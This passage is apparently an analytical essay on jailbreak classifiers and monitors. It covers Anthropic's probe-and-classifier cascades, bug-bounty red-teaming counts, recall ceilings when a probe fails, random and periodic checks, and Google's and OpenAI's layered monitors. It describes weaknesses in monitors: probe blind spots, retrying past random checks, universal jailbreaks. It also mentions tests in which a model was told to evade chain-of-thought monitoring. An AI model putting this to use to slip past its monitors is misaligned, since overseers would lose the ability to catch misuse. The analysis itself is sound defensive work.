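But the joint version also used a larger model to check replies, which made it about 50% more expensive to run. Testing a Haiku-sized classifier that read only replies would have shown how much of the gain came from using a larger model. The two versions also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 with the joint one. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference mattered little, because robustness in earlier tests depended mainly on the classifiers.

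Evading the monitors can make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of the kind that got past the separate classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

### How much the counts can show

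With so few vulnerabilities, chance could explain the difference between the versions. If red-teamers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution. For a count of 2, the 95% interval runs from the mean $\lambda_1$ at which 2 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time to the mean $\lambda_2$ at which 2 or fewer would:

$$1 - e^{-\lambda_1}(1+\lambda_1) = 0.025, \qquad e^{-\lambda_2}\left(1+\lambda_2+\tfrac{\lambda_2^2}{2}\right) = 0.025$$

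The solutions are 0.24 and 7.22. Dividing by 226,000 queries gives a range of 1.1 to 32.0 vulnerabilities per million queries. The table gives the same calculation for all four versions, next to the refusal rates and costs that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Version | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries (95% interval) | Live traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
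| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 0.073% | 100 |
| One joint classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two joint classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade of probe and joint classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The interval for the joint classifier covers almost all of the interval for the separate classifiers. The rates could still differ even though the intervals overlap, so a direct test is more informative. The joint classifier received 24.5% of the two versions' queries. If both versions were equally vulnerable, 2 or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the joint classifier about 25% of the time. Anthropic would need about 2.2 million queries for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the 5% significance level.

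Both cascades also read the prompt and reply together. Across the three joint versions, red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. If joint reading made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence for joint reading, but the cascades also had newer classifiers and faced different red-teaming rules. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance, and gave red-teamers practice questions with marking lists. Removing the allowance would probably lower the number of vulnerabilities per query, and practice would probably raise it.

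One red-teamer may find several related vulnerabilities, which would make the true intervals wider than those in the table. The query totals add to the uncertainty because they include only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a rule meant to exclude anyone using the access for other purposes. The rule would also exclude a red-teamer who almost never triggered the classifier, so the totals depend partly on the classifier being tested.

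A bounty programme also can't establish the limit of what a determined attacker could do. Nobody in the programme found a single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two text classifiers. Experts outside the programme did find such universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

### The production cascade

In the cascade of two text classifiers, the smaller one, about a third the size of the larger, screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. If compute is proportional to size, screening accounts for $0.33/(0.33+0.10)$, or 77%, of the total, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe removes most of the compute used for screening.

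The production system does this with a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of live traffic to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system decides using the weighted sum described earlier, 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the text classifier's.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no strategy that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's. The system had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, but this is weak evidence that it is the most robust. At the rate measured for the single joint classifier, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.8 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none 48% of the time. The result is consistent with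 the system being as robust as the joint classifier at about a fortieth of the compute, but it could also be somewhat more or less robust.

Cunningham and colleagues measured false alarms in a shadow deployment, running the system on live traffic without letting its results affect users. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in every 110 that the probe escalated. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. The figure covers all flagged queries, including any harmful ones, but this makes little difference if nearly all traffic is harmless.

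The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Anthropic's newer version of the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of live traffic. The production system's rate is only about a third lower than that, and slightly higher than the single joint classifier's 0.038%. These rates come from different models and periods, so some of the differences may be due to what users were asking.

### If the probe stops detecting harm

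A cascade can catch only the harmful exchanges that its first stage passes on. If the probe escalates a share $e$ of them and the second stage flags a share $r$ of those, then

$$\text{recall} = e \times r \le e$$

Suppose a working probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second-stage text classifier flags 90% of these, for a recall of 86%. If the probe can no longer distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones, it will escalate about 5.5% of both. Recall then falls to 5%, and even a perfect text classifier could raise it only to 5.5%.

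This ceiling is calculated. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test what happens when the probe is disabled or corrupted, and they don't say whether the one successful strategy avoided escalation or got past the combined score. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 10% for the cascade of two text classifiers. Escalating less traffic saves money, but it also lowers the recall that remains after the first stage fails.

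The ceiling applies to single exchanges, and a dangerous project may need many. If each exchange has an independent 5.5% chance of being escalated to the text classifier, the chance that at least one of 20 is escalated is $1 - 0.945^{20}$, or 68%. This would help an operator who suspends accounts after a confirmed alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, applies similar reasoning to biological and chemical weapons. It treats a single reply getting past one layer of defence as less serious, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help. But someone who has learned to keep the probe's score low can do so in every exchange, and then the chances aren't independent.

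It is unclear how often a probe would fail this badly. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output, but gives no measurement of the difference. Wen and colleagues' attack cut a probe's recall by about half, although it required access to the model's internals that Claude's users don't have. A change to the model could also make the probe less reliable, even without an attack.

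### Random and periodic checks

An operator could guard against this failure by also sending the text classifier some of the exchanges that the probe clears. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues tested this, so the figures here are calculated from assumed rates.

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. The text classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The operator also runs it on a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe clears, which raises the number of text-classifier checks by 17%. When the probe works normally and misses 5 harmful exchanges a day, the random checks find about one every three weeks. If the probe stops detecting harmful exchanges, they find about six a week.

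Reviewers would also have to read about nine false alarms a day, but this is far less work than reading unflagged exchanges at random. The operator could notice the failure within a week or two.

Random checks do much less to block harmful replies. When the probe is blind, checking 1% of cleared exchanges raises the maximum recall from 5.5% to 6.4%. Checking 10% raises it to 15%, but makes the text classifier run 2.7 times as often.

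Randomly checked exchanges should also have their own alarm rule, based on the text classifier's score alone. If the system still used the weighted sum, a low probe score could hide the cases the operator is looking for. With a probe logit of −6, the text classifier's logit would have to exceed 7.3, a probability of more than 99.9%, to bring the sum above zero.

Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit random policies by repeating a query until they get a favourable outcome. The danger is greatest if the operator saves money by randomly skipping checks on suspicious exchanges. If a check runs only 90% of the time, an attacker it would otherwise stop needs about ten attempts on average to avoid it. Adding random checks to a fixed cascade doesn't create this weakness, because the exchanges they cover would otherwise always have gone through. An attacker could still retry after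 being caught, so the operator might do better to select whole accounts for checking instead of single exchanges.

Another option is to run the text classifier on all traffic periodically. Doing this for one full day a month takes about as much compute as checking 3.3% of cleared exchanges at random. In the same example, a full check would find about 85 harmful exchanges that a failed probe had cleared that day. But if the probe failed just after a full check, the failure could go unnoticed for a month, whereas random checks would find about three missed cases on the first day. Full checks are most useful right after a known change, such as a model update.

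Running the text classifier on all traffic would remove the ceiling. Anthropic estimates that the production system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Nearly all of that goes to the text classifier, so full coverage would raise the overhead to about 18%. Adding a small text classifier as a second screen would take less compute than full coverage, but it would still use up most of what Anthropic saved by switching to a probe.

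### Google's probe cascade

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini, but their published error rates come from test sets of cyberattack prompts. Their cascade lets the probe decide clear cases and defers about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Deferring a random 8% would lower the probe's weighted error rate only from 2.64% to 2.59%. The cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone (2.04%) because it deferred the cases on which the probe was least certain.

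The overlapping error bars measure different sources of uncertainty. The probe's error bar shows how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and again chose the one that did best on validation data. Flash's reflects only the limited number of test prompts. The cascade's combines both sources, but most of it comes from the probe, which decides about 92% of cases. None of the error bars accounts for a fault that develops after deployment.

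The probe also limits what this cascade can catch. If it defers 8% of harmless traffic to Flash and then stops distinguishing attacks from that traffic, Flash would receive only 8% of attacks. The probe would also flag the few attacks that scored above its upper threshold, but at its ordinary threshold it flagged only 0.7% of short harmless prompts. Recall would therefore be at most about 9%, or about 4% if the probe defers only 3% of cases. These limits are also calculated, since Kramár and colleagues didn't test a failed probe.

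The researchers did test automated attacks, in which a language model rewrote harmful requests as stories. An attack succeeded only if it evaded the monitor and obtained a reply at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. After they optimised the attacker's instructions, its single-attempt success rate rose from 20% to 26%. Telling the attacker which attempts had failed, over up to ten rounds, worked no better than repeating the first round independently.

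The 26% isn't comparable with Anthropic's one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Google counted every harmful reply to a single cyberattack request, whereas Anthropic counted only strategies that worked on at least six of eight weapons questions. Many of the attempts Anthropic didn't count may have produced a harmful answer to one question.

### OpenAI's layered monitors

OpenAI describes several layers of protection for GPT-6 Astra, including the model's own refusals, monitors around the model and later searches for misuse. A new monitor also reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and intervenes in real time if it detects severe misbehaviour. OpenAI runs this monitor on all tool use, which it says takes significant compute. If the full monitor examines every such case, detection isn't limited to the cases that a lightweight first stage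 would flag.

One of that monitor's inputs, the model's chain of thought, has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitors can learn less from Astra's chain of thought than from its predecessor's. This is based mainly on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

The system card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI uses in production, so they measure only how well the model itself refuses. The tests can't show how often an attack that defeats the refusals would also get past the classifiers.
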